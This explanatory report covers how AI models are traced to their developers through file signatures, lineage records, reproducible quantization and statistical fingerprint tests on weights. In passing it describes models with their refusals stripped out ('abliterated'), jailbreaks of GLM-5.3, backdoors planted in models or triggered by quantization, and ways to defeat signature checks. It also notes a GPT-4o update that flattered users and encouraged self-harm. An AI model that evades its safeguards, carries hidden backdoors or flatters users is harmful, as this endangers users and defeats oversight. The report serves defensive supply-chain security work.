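# Developer identity and attribution as an AI safety mechanism

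## What it means to attribute a model to its developer

Attribution means linking an AI model to the person or organisation that made it. This can matter when a fraudster uses a model to deceive people, or when a model introduces a hidden flaw into a hospital's software. Models often have several developers, each changing what the last had published. To identify them, researchers, hosting platforms and governments have proposed cryptographic signatures on a model's files, fingerprints that show whether two models share an origin, registries, and identity checks on developers. These tools establish different facts, and much of the confusion about them comes from treating those facts as the same.

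### Weights, releases and derivatives

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (often billions) that it learns in training. The weights determine how the model behaves. Developers store them as files, and anyone with the files and a suitable computer can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. OpenAI cannot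 do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones in ability. The UK's AI Security Institute tests both kinds on hacking tasks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two leading open models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier.

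People rarely use an open-weight model exactly as its developer released it. They treat it as a base model and make derivatives from it. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, which can teach a model the vocabulary of tax law or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run. The model behaves much as before, although the contents of its file are very different. Some builders merge several models by averaging their weights. In distillation, a builder trains a new model on the outputs of another, so the new model may imitate the old one closely without sharing any of its weights.

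A model can go through several of these steps in succession. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped families of models on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing them. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members, and IBM made one of them. The other 146 were fine-tunes and quantized versions spanning five generations, many made by volunteers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that three groups specialising in repackaging other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads from the platform, and that models from unaffiliated individuals made up about 39% of downloads in 2025.

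Records of who made a model, and which model it was made from, are poor. Hugging Face has a field where uploaders can name the parent model, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that the field is optional and that the platform does not verify it. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face named a parent.

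### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whose model this is may want to know any of the following:

- Are these the exact files that the named developer released?
- Which earlier model or models did it come from? The chain of ancestors is the model's lineage.
- Which legal person, meaning a human being or a company that a court can hold responsible, answers for it?

The easiest question to settle is whether a file is identical to the developer's. A hash is a short digest of a file that changes if any byte of the file changes, so anyone who has the developer's genuine hash can compare it with the hash of the file in question. A match is very strong evidence that the files are identical, but an investigator can conclude little from a mismatch, because a quantized copy of the genuine model fails the comparison just as a forgery does.

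In real disputes, the three answers can differ widely. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word and contained malicious software. It topped the platform's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes that count as almost certainly inflated. The files were plainly not OpenAI's, and HiddenLayer could publish hashes of the harmful ones so that others would recognise them. It was much less clear who had uploaded them. HiddenLayer connected the repository to a second account and reported a possible link to an earlier campaign, based on a shared internet domain.

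An impostor releases its own files under someone else's name, whereas the builder of a disguised derivative presents a model derived from someone else's as original work. In July 2025 an anonymous group published statistics suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied it, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the analysis. A valid signature on the files would not have helped settle the dispute, because it was about the model's lineage and Huawei had already released the model under its own name.

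Some builders are untraceable, even though they may say openly which model they started from. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that its uploader had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliterating a model means removing the part of its internal machinery that makes it refuse requests. The uploader named the parent model in the title, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, identifies the maker only by a username, Audnai.

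Even an answer about lineage can be partial. As Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Witness Overlap*, many tests can show that two models are related without showing which came first. Similarity is the same in both directions, so if two companies accuse each other of copying, a positive result from such a test could leave the dispute unresolved. Tests can also give wrong results. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, distinguish a false match, in which the verifier accepts an unrelated model as a relative, from a false miss, in which it rejects a genuine derivative. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst error a lineage tool can make, and they set their own tool to abstain when the evidence is middling.

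### A fraud, worked backwards

In a hypothetical case, a company releases an open-weight chat model under its own name. A fine-tuner trains it on customer-service conversations to make it sound like a bank's staff, which weakens its refusals, perhaps unintentionally. (Casper and colleagues cite evidence that even well-meant fine-tuning can do this.) Another party quantizes the fine-tuned model so that it runs on a laptop. An anonymous account uploads the quantized file under a new title, without mentioning its parent model. A fraudster downloads it and uses it to persuade bank customers to move their savings.

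Every step except the fraud is ordinary, and a similar chain was discovered in November 2026. The security site malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones from two accounts, which users had downloaded 2,428 times in total. The most popular appears from its title to be a Qwen model that was modified to remove its refusals and then converted to GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers. The uploader's account was new. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), nobody has tied either account to a known group. The victims in that case had downloaded the files themselves. The investigator's job is harder in the invented fraud because the victims are bank customers who never saw a model file.

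The investigator starts from the harm and has to work back towards the original release.

| Step | What the investigator needs to know |
|---|---|
| Use in the fraud | Did a model write the messages, and who ran it? Does the model file survive, say on a seized computer, or only the messages? |
| Upload | Which account posted the file, and when? Who controls the account? Is that person also the quantizer, or the fraudster? |
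| Quantization | Which model went in? Did the quantizer change anything besides the precision? |
| Fine-tuning | Which base model did the fine-tuner use, and which version? On what data? Did the training weaken the safeguards, and was that the aim? |
| Original release | Are the base files really the company's? What safeguards and warnings came with them? Which company released them, and under which country's law? |

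Hashes may establish that the seized file is the uploaded one, but they can't trace it further back, because quantization has changed the file and it matches nothing the company published. A lineage test might trace it further, but would probably identify only the company's base model, because that is the kind of model such tests have on record. Bin Adil and Aamir's reference database, for example, holds 37 base models. The investigator would then know the party least directly connected to the fraud, but nothing about the fine-tuner, the quantizer or the uploader. The platform's account records could identify the uploader, if the uploader gave true details, but not where the file came from. If only the messages survive, the investigator has no weights to test.

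### How attribution is supposed to make AI safer

Knowing who made a model can prevent harm only indirectly. Advocates rely on four ways this could happen, each of which depends on a further premise.

The most intuitive way attribution could improve safety is deterrence. A builder who expects people to trace a harmful model back to them will take more care, or will not release it. This assumes that the builder thinks they are likely to be discovered and has something to lose if they are. Both are plausible for a company with customers and a reputation, but much less so for someone known only by a username. A month after Hugging Face took down Audnai's model, Stokel-Walker found several others from the same account still on the platform, including another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed.

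A second hope is that attribution will speed up incident response. If researchers find a flaw in a base model, a record of its derivatives shows who else needs a warning. This assumes that derivatives tend to share the base model's flaws, and there is decent evidence that they do. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites work showing that hostile prompts crafted against a base model succeed more often on its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts crafted against unrelated models. It also cites a method for detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off) that relies on the base model's weights and works less well without them. Faster incident response looks like the best supported of the four routes. It also requires only lineage, so a defender can act without learning anyone's legal name, but cannot recall copies already on other people's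 machines.

Enforcing a legal duty also requires that the duty exist, that it fall on the party the investigator has found, and that some court or regulator be able to reach that party. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable. In the fraud case, the company, the fine-tuner and the quantizer might be in three different countries and have broken no law in any of them. Platforms face the same difficulty in enforcing their own rules. Hugging Face forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access to computer systems, yet in July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. These models were easy to find because their makers had labelled them, but it was hard to decide whether a model without refusals counts as a model designed for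 attack.

Finally, attribution might help users choose safer models, provided they can see a model's true origin and that origin is a reasonable guide to its safety. At present, users often can't see the true origin. The name on a download page may belong to a repackager, and the impostor that HiddenLayer found shows that a high download count is weak evidence of authenticity. Developers appear to be doing little about this. Casper and colleagues read the technical documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found no mention of provenance methods, though they caution that a developer may use a technique without reporting it.

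The second condition is even shakier, because a well-known developer may still release a dangerous model. Z.ai, for example, is well known. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the company's GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". When Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, in August, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and meanwhile gave access only to selected security partners.

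The precautions seem not to have been enough. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They published this for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models and has an interest in the comparison. They also acknowledge that the model's cyber capabilities help people who defend computer systems. Still, nobody investigating GLM-5.3 had to ask who made it, because Z.ai's name was on it from the start. By early October, Audnai had put a version without the safeguards on Hugging Face.

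## Signing a model and recording its later changes

A developer who publishes a model can attach a cryptographic signature to it. Anyone who downloads the files can then check that they are the ones the developer released. Software companies have long signed their programs this way, but model developers started much later. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of a tool for signing models. It noted that hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle did not show whether an uploaded model matched the one its makers had trained.

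A signature covers one set of files. Once someone fine-tunes or quantizes the model, the signature no longer matches the files, and anyone tracing the model has to rely on records of the changes, which are much patchier than the signatures.

### How the signature works

A model usually comes as several files: the weights, often split into pieces, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers all of them with one signature. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, and staff at Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led the work. The procedure has five steps:

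1. The signing program hashes every file, usually with a standard function called SHA-256. It can hash a very large file in pieces to save time.
2. It writes a manifest, which is a list of the files with the hash of each.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this manifest, but cannot produce such a signature themselves.
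4. The program saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file, which the developer publishes beside the model. Because this signature is detached, the model's own files stay as they were, and the method works with any file format.
5. The user's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files it has downloaded, and compares the results with the list.

The manifest avoids the problems of two simpler signing methods. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if a developer signed each file separately, someone could combine validly signed files from different versions into a model the developer never released. If the developer signed everything as a single block, a user who needed only some of the files would have to download and check them all.

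Suppose a company releases a model in four files, and someone with access to a download server changes one byte in the last file. The hashes below are invented and shortened from their usual 64 characters.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 7c1e…90ab | 7c1e…90ab |
| tokenizer.json | 03fd…d2e7 | 03fd…d2e7 |
| weights-1.safetensors | b85a…4416 | b85a…4416 |
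| weights-2.safetensors | e29b…07c3 | 51d4…fa68 |

The signature is still valid because the manifest hasn't changed, but the fourth hash doesn't match, so verification fails. The user now knows that the file differs from the company's, but not who changed it or whether the change was malicious, because a copying error would give the same result.

The attacker could try to hide the change by writing the new hash into the manifest, but that would invalidate the signature. They could also sign the altered manifest with their own key, in which case every hash would match and the signature would be valid. Accepting a valid signature from just anyone therefore gives a user almost no protection, so the instructions for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the standard tool, have the user state whose signature to expect.

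There are two easier attacks. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, observes that an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature, so a checker has to reject unsigned models as well as those with invalid signatures. The attacker can also substitute an older version that the same developer signed, perhaps one with a known flaw, and it will pass the check. Kliukovkin's remedy is to check the model's name and version as well as the signer, although the proposal leaves open how to ensure that a version is recent.

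### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

The format lets developers choose how they sign. If a developer signs with a bare key, the user must learn from a reliable source which public key belongs to that developer. A certificate attaches a name to the key, and a certificate authority that the user already trusts can vouch for the link. Developers can also issue their own certificates, but then nobody else vouches for the link. With any of these methods, the developer usually keeps a private key for months or years, and a thief who copies it can sign malicious models in the developer's name.

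Sigstore, an open-source project within OpenSSF, offers an alternative called keyless signing, which uses a temporary key. The signer logs in with an existing Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and the login provider issues a token confirming the login. Sigstore's certificate authority accepts the token and issues a certificate that ties the temporary key to the account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign a model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log, where anyone can add entries but nobody can remove them. The log entry lets users verify the signature long after the certificate has expired. An automated training system can sign models the same way under its own identity, without an employee logging in.

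The log also lets a company watch for signatures that it did not authorise. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents this as protection against a rogue insider who releases a model as if it were the company's. However, an insider with access to the account can still sign, and the company finds out only if someone is monitoring the log.

With keyless signing, developers don't have to guard a key for years, which is probably why Sigstore recommends it as the default. But users have to trust the login provider and Sigstore itself, and anyone who takes over the account a developer signs with, such as a GitHub account, can sign models as that developer.

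### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key, or someone logged in to a particular account, signed a list of exactly these files. Signing would have exposed the impostor that HiddenLayer found on Hugging Face if OpenAI had signed the genuine model and people downloading the fake had looked for OpenAI's signature. With a signature, users also do not have to trust the hub not to change the files.

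A signature doesn't prove anyone's legal identity. An address ending in ibm.com is good evidence that IBM controls the account, because IBM controls the domain. A free account with a company's name in its title is hardly evidence at all, and verifying the person behind it takes separate checks. If a signed model turns out to have been tampered with, users can trace it to an account. Google (2023) was too optimistic in writing that they could trace it directly to the malicious actor, who would presumably open a new account for the purpose. An unnamed developer can still show that several releases come from the same source by signing them all with the same key.

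A signature also doesn't prove that a model is safe. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Z.ai could sign GLM-5.3 and Audnai could sign the version without safeguards, and both signatures would be valid. A developer could also sign a model after secretly training a backdoor into it.

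Signers can add claims about a model, such as its score on a safety test. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the claim may still be false. Under the approach CoSAI recommends, users decide whose claims to believe and stop trusting anyone they catch lying. This seems reasonable for large companies, which expect to be around for years, but less so for accounts that are easy to replace.

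A signature could help a company show that a harmful file was someone else's altered copy. If the file was the company's own, the signature makes it harder for the company to deny releasing it and has no bearing on whether the company took enough care. CoSAI therefore goes too far in saying that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails.

Finally, the signature doesn't protect files that the manifest omits. Some omissions are harmless. For example, Sigstore's tool skips the housekeeping files of Git, the system hubs use to track versions. But if a developer leaves out a script that runs when the model loads, an attacker can replace the script without invalidating the signature.

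### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA appears to have gone furthest. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and the catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge. In a guide to its security practices, NVIDIA calls signing all the models in the catalogue an "eventual goal", which suggests that some were still unsigned when it wrote the guide.

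Other developers have followed to varying degrees. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced that the company had signed all of its Command models on Hugging Face. IBM publishes signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. It signs the models from a shared account, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, so the signature identifies the company but not the employee who released the model.

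OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, a hub owned by Google, that automatically signs each model during upload using the uploader's account. Uploaders have nothing extra to do, so this could cover far more models than asking each developer to sign. But if somebody tampers with a model between training and upload, the hub will sign the tampered version. For this reason, CoSAI advises developers to sign as soon as training ends.

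The available counts of signed work across Hugging Face predate the new format. Hugging Face lets users sign their commits, the changes they make to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that the platform did not expose its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on Hugging Face's own display of which signatures were valid. Signing has surely become more common since the 2023 study.

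A signature helps only if someone checks it, and most software that runs models doesn't do so by default. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums (short digests of the files), but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate task. The user has to identify the right version of the model, download the model, signature and certificate, and run a command. IBM's users also run the check themselves.

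KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of servers, has the same gap. It usually downloads the weights each time it starts a new copy of the model and runs them without checking their signatures. Administrators can install an add-on that checks signatures on the models they select. Kliukovkin, a KServe contributor, has proposed building the check into its downloader, but the proposal was still under review in July 2026.

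Speed is a poor reason to leave verification off, though it may explain part of the reluctance. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor takes several minutes. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moved the hashing to the graphics chips that run the model and made it up to 269 times faster. A simpler fix is to hash the model during the download. When Kliukovkin did this with a 140-gigabyte model, the delay was less than 0.1%, compared with 53% when the hashing waited until the download had finished. Checking the signature adds a little more time, but that time doesn't grow with the size of the model.

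### What hubs record about a model's parents

CoSAI recommends that anyone who fine-tunes, distils or quantizes a model sign the result and link the new signature to the parent's. A complete chain of signatures would document the model's whole lineage, but the chain breaks if any developer in it doesn't sign. Nearly all the signing described above is of the simplest kind, in which a developer signs its own finished files.

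Most models instead have, at most, an optional and unverified declaration of their parent model on the hub. Hugging Face once asked volunteers to fill in missing declarations by hand, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, but many are still missing. *TensorDex* (2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the platform in March 2026 and found that 74% had no information about the family a model belonged to. The share was lower among the top fifth by downloads, but still more than half. Some of these models were presumably trained from scratch and have no parent to declare, so the figures overstate how many builders omitted one.

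The model card, a free-text description, fills only some of the gaps. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) searched the cards in 2,055 test cases where the base model was known and found the base model's name in about 54% of them.

It is harder to say how often the declarations are wrong. *TensorDex* reports that users frequently copy the details from another repository or edit them in ways that misstate the lineage, but gives no rate. The nearest thing to a measurement is in an older paper, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), which analysed more than 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no card or a card with no useful information about where the model came from. It also estimated, from a reading of 500 cards, that fewer than half of the informative ones named the model's immediate parent. Many named only the original ancestor. This is more imprecise than dishonest,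 but it would hide the fine-tuner in the bank fraud described earlier, because the quantized file would appear to come straight from the company's base model.

Large companies also release models without naming the model they were built from. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own. According to VentureBeat, within hours a developer known as Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displays an application's requests, and found that the model's internal name contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" is a common abbreviation for reinforcement learning, a form of further training.

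Cursor soon confirmed it. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that a co-founder, Aman Sanger, called the omission "a miss". Another executive, Lee Robinson, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute and Cursor's own training for the rest. Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership, so it was not stolen. However, VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not at first have met the licence's requirement to credit Kimi.

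The discovery depended on luck. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception on its previous model, and it quickly did so again. A leftover name is also fairly weak evidence, since engineers can call a model anything, and Cursor's admission settled the matter. Signing would not have helped, because Cursor could have signed Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. Its customers also never received the weights, so they had no files to check or compare.

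### Bills of materials and build attestations

Businesses that buy software often ask for a bill of materials, which lists the software's components. The equivalent for a model lists its base model, training datasets, licence and supporting software. SPDX and CycloneDX are two standard formats for these bills, and programs can generate them automatically. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) generated bills from the platform's metadata and left missing entries blank to measure the gaps. A bill made this way is no more complete or accurate than what the uploader entered. Sharif, who has drafted a proposed internet standard for tracing models, objects that the two formats describe a model's lineage but provide no cryptographic way to verify it.

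A build attestation is a signed statement of how someone produced a file. The best-known format, from the software security framework SLSA, records the platform that ran the job, its inputs and its outputs. If a developer fine-tunes a model on a cloud service, the service can attest that the job produced the new model from starting weights and a dataset, each identified by its hash. This is stronger evidence than the developer's own declaration on a hub, because a developer who wants to conceal the parent model has to deceive the service or enlist its help.

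An attestation's reliability depends on how much of the job the service can observe. SLSA lists the inputs "if known" and doesn't directly record everything that passes between the job and the platform while the job runs. Attestation is also voluntary. Cursor could have published an attestation for Composer 2 that listed Kimi K2.5 as an input, but a company that leaves the parent model out of its launch announcement is unlikely to do so.

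Sharif wants to join these pieces into a signed chain from the training data to each answer a model gives. So far this is one person's draft, not an adopted standard.

### Checking a quantized file against its original

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized version in the GGUF format, usually made by someone other than the original developer, so the developer's signature doesn't cover the files they run. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines whether an outsider could link a quantized file to the signed original by repeating the quantization and checking that the result matches the published file bit for bit. This method works well for ordinary software. Independent testers can rebuild over 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and get identical files.

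To repeat a quantization, the outsider needs the original weights and the recipe, meaning the precision chosen for each part of the model. Many quantizers also use a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. The outsider also needs to know the version of the quantization program, how it was compiled, and the type of processor used.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a usable file. They checked the files and model cards for each requirement, and none of the 198 recorded enough. The original weights and calibration file were obtainable for up to 148, but no repository specified the full build environment. Nineteen cards named the version of llama.cpp, the usual quantization program, and one listed some of the compiler settings.

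The zero is less serious than it sounds, partly because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. The result also covers only what quantizers disclose, and someone who guessed the missing settings might still succeed. Those settings do affect the file, because of the way computers round numbers.

To calculate a × b + c, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can do both in one operation and round once. Suppose it keeps three significant digits, a and b are both 1.23, and c is 0.0041. The product is 1.5129. Rounding that to 1.51 before adding c gives 1.5141, which rounds to 1.51. Adding c before rounding gives 1.5170, which rounds to 1.52.

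Differences this small would normally not matter, but they can change the quantizer's output. The quantizer divides the weights into blocks and searches for the scaling factor that loses the least accuracy in each one. When two candidates are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the quantizer picks, and so which numbers it stores for the block. With default settings, an Apple computer and a Linux machine with a different type of processor produced different files for three of the four kinds of quantization that Liu and Tsai tried. When they turned off the combined operation, the files matched for all four kinds. The change made the model's predictions about 0.06% worse on a standard measure, too little to distinguish from chance.

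Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight published files, two from each of four repositories by the same quantizer. They reproduced one using only what the model cards disclosed. With the exact recipe, which they could read from the published files, and the right rounding setting, they reproduced seven of the eight on the Linux machine and five on the Apple one. Two of the Apple failures were trivial, since the files differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros. The file that failed on both machines came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor it is compiled on, and none of the six configurations they tried matched it.

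They could not recreate the calibration file either. Starting from the same model and the same sample text, they got slightly different values for all 186 entries, and using their version changed 141 of the 335 parts of the quantized model. Quantizers therefore need to publish the calibration file itself, not just name the sample text.

So the problem looks fixable for new files, at least with llama.cpp, but the evidence is narrow. All four repositories in the main trial came from one quantizer and contained Qwen models, although a file from IBM's Granite family also matched once the researchers supplied the recipe.

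Liu and Tsai explain that if the quantizer signs the finished file, the signature shows who published it but not whether it is a faithful copy of the original at lower precision. A dishonest quantizer can insert a backdoor and still produce a valid signature. In the bank fraud, a signature on the quantized file would help the investigator find the quantizer, but the investigator would have to compare the file with the original to learn whether the quantizer had changed anything besides the precision.

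A checker may be able to accept a rebuild that is nearly identical. Liu and Tsai found that honest rebuilds differed from one another in small ways, whereas random tampering tended to make larger changes, so a statistical test could often tell them apart. But a checker who doesn't know the build environment has to tolerate a wider range of differences, and in a model with 1.5 billion weights, up to about two million altered values could go undetected. Carefully chosen changes were even harder to detect. By slightly adjusting the values for a single word, the researchers made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their tests detected the change.

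Checking a random sample of the file doesn't solve this. If the checker rebuilds a fraction f of the blocks and someone has altered m of them, the chance of missing every altered block is roughly (1 − f)^m. For a 95% chance of finding an altered block, the checker has to rebuild about 26% of the file if ten blocks were altered, and 95% if only one was.

Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact rebuilding. The quantizer would sign a manifest of everything that went into the file, including the calibration file and build settings. Independent rebuilders would then recreate the file and publish their results in a public log, so that ordinary users wouldn't have to rebuild it themselves. None of the standards they examined requires this information. Sharif's draft, for example, includes a hash of the quantization program, but a checker can't learn from a hash how to compile an equivalent program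 on another machine. A proposed change to llama.cpp that would make its results consistent was still waiting for approval in September 2026.

Where exact rebuilding isn't possible, hardware attestation could replace it. Some processors have a protected area that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, and can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Someone who quantizes a model could use such a processor to show that a particular tool turned the signed original into the published file, without anyone having to repeat the work. Users would have to trust the chip's maker and the tool, and the protection has to cover every chip that handles the model. Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, designed their system to check models on graphics chips, but its hardware attestation depends on an upcoming Intel feature that extends the protected area from the main processor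 to those chips.

Neither rebuilding nor attestation would catch a flaw in the original model. Researchers have shown that a developer can prepare a model that behaves normally at full precision but maliciously once someone quantizes it. A person who quantized it honestly would produce the harmful version, and both checks would show that the quantization was done correctly.

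## Testing whether two sets of weights share an origin

Signatures and provenance records exist only if a developer creates them, but a tester who has the weights of two models can compare them directly. If one model derives from the other, or both derive from a third, their weights usually resemble each other far more than they would by chance. This resemblance is an intrinsic fingerprint, meaning that ordinary training produces it without anyone planting it. The tester needs no key, record or permission from either developer, and can examine models released before the test existed.

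### Why the random start matters

Before training begins, a developer sets the model's weights to random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, which come to respond to particular patterns in text. The units are interchangeable at first, and the random numbers influence which patterns each one comes to respond to. If unit 7 starts out slightly more sensitive to dates than its neighbours, training may strengthen that sensitivity until unit 7 handles dates. In a second run with different random numbers, unit 4,012 might handle them instead. Real units rarely specialise this neatly, but the same principle applies. A unit's position makes no difference to how well the model works.

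Fine-tuning starts from a model's existing weights and usually changes them slightly. If unit 7 responded to dates before fine-tuning, it usually still does afterward, because moving that function to another unit wouldn't improve the model's performance. Models with a common ancestor therefore tend to have similar units in the same positions, whereas unrelated models don't, even if they were trained on the same text.

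*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that a model with random initial weights is more likely to produce some outputs than others before any training, and that these biases remain detectable throughout later training.

### A test that shuffles the units

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the most rigorous way to compare two sets of weights. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to disprove, is that the two models started from independent random weights. This is written H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' weights and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The test treats only the starting weights as random, so two models with independent starting weights count as independent even if they learned from identical data or one learned from the other's outputs.

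To judge whether a similarity is surprising, the tester has to know how similar unrelated models would be. Training many new models to find out would be ruinously expensive. Zhu and colleagues make substitutes by shuffling the hidden units of one of the models. In the type of layer they mainly study, the calculation is

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux))

Here x is the layer's input, σ is a simple function that the layer applies to each number, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The matrices G and U have one row for each hidden unit, and D has one column for each. If the tester reorders the rows of G and U and the columns of D in the same way, the layer adds up the same contributions in a different order and gives the same output. Training was just as likely to produce the reordered weights as the original ones.

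The test has three steps:

1. Measure how similar the two models are, for example by the distance between their weights.
2. Shuffle the first model's units at random and measure the similarity again. Do this T times.
3. Count the shuffled copies that are more similar to the second model than the original is. Call this number k, and break any ties at random.

The p-value, the probability of a match at least this strong if the models were unrelated, is

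p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

If the models are unrelated, the original order of the units has no special connection to the second model, so it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with its T shuffled copies. This makes the p-value exact. If the models are related, shuffling destroys the unit-by-unit match, so the original order ranks first.

With 99 shuffled copies, p is 1/100, or 0.01, if the original model is a closer match than every copy. If four copies are closer matches, p is 0.05. However close the match, p can't go below 0.01 with only 99 copies. A p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence when searching a large hub, because comparing one base model with a million unrelated models would produce about 10,000 false matches on average. To reach a p-value of one in a million, a tester would need 999,999 copies and would have to compare billions of weights for each.

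The guarantee assumes that the first model's random start and training method both treat all hidden units alike, as the usual methods do. Training units at different speeds according to their position, for instance, would violate this assumption. Zhu and colleagues extend the proof to cover dropout, an older technique that switches off random units during training.

The test requires no assumptions about how the second model was made, so a company can test a rival's model without trusting the rival. But the guarantee covers only false matches. If the rival shuffled the units after copying the model, the test would probably miss the connection. Both models must also have the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement and sizes of layers.

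### How the p-value becomes so small

Zhu and colleagues avoid the 0.01 floor with a different measure of similarity. A program pairs each hidden unit in one model with a unit in the other, choosing partners with similar weights and using each unit once. In related models, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In unrelated models the partners come in random order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how orderly the pairing is:

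r = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, and dᵢ is the difference between the positions of unit i and its partner. A perfectly ordered pairing gives r = 1, and a random one gives a value near 0. For random orders, t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)) approximately follows the t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom, so the tester can calculate the p-value without making shuffled copies.

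Suppose a layer has only five units and their partners are units 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5. The squared differences add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and the p-value is about 0.02. The same correlation among 1,000 units would give a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰, because a random order of 1,000 items almost never comes so close to the correct order. Real layers are larger still, with 14,336 of these units in each layer of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B.

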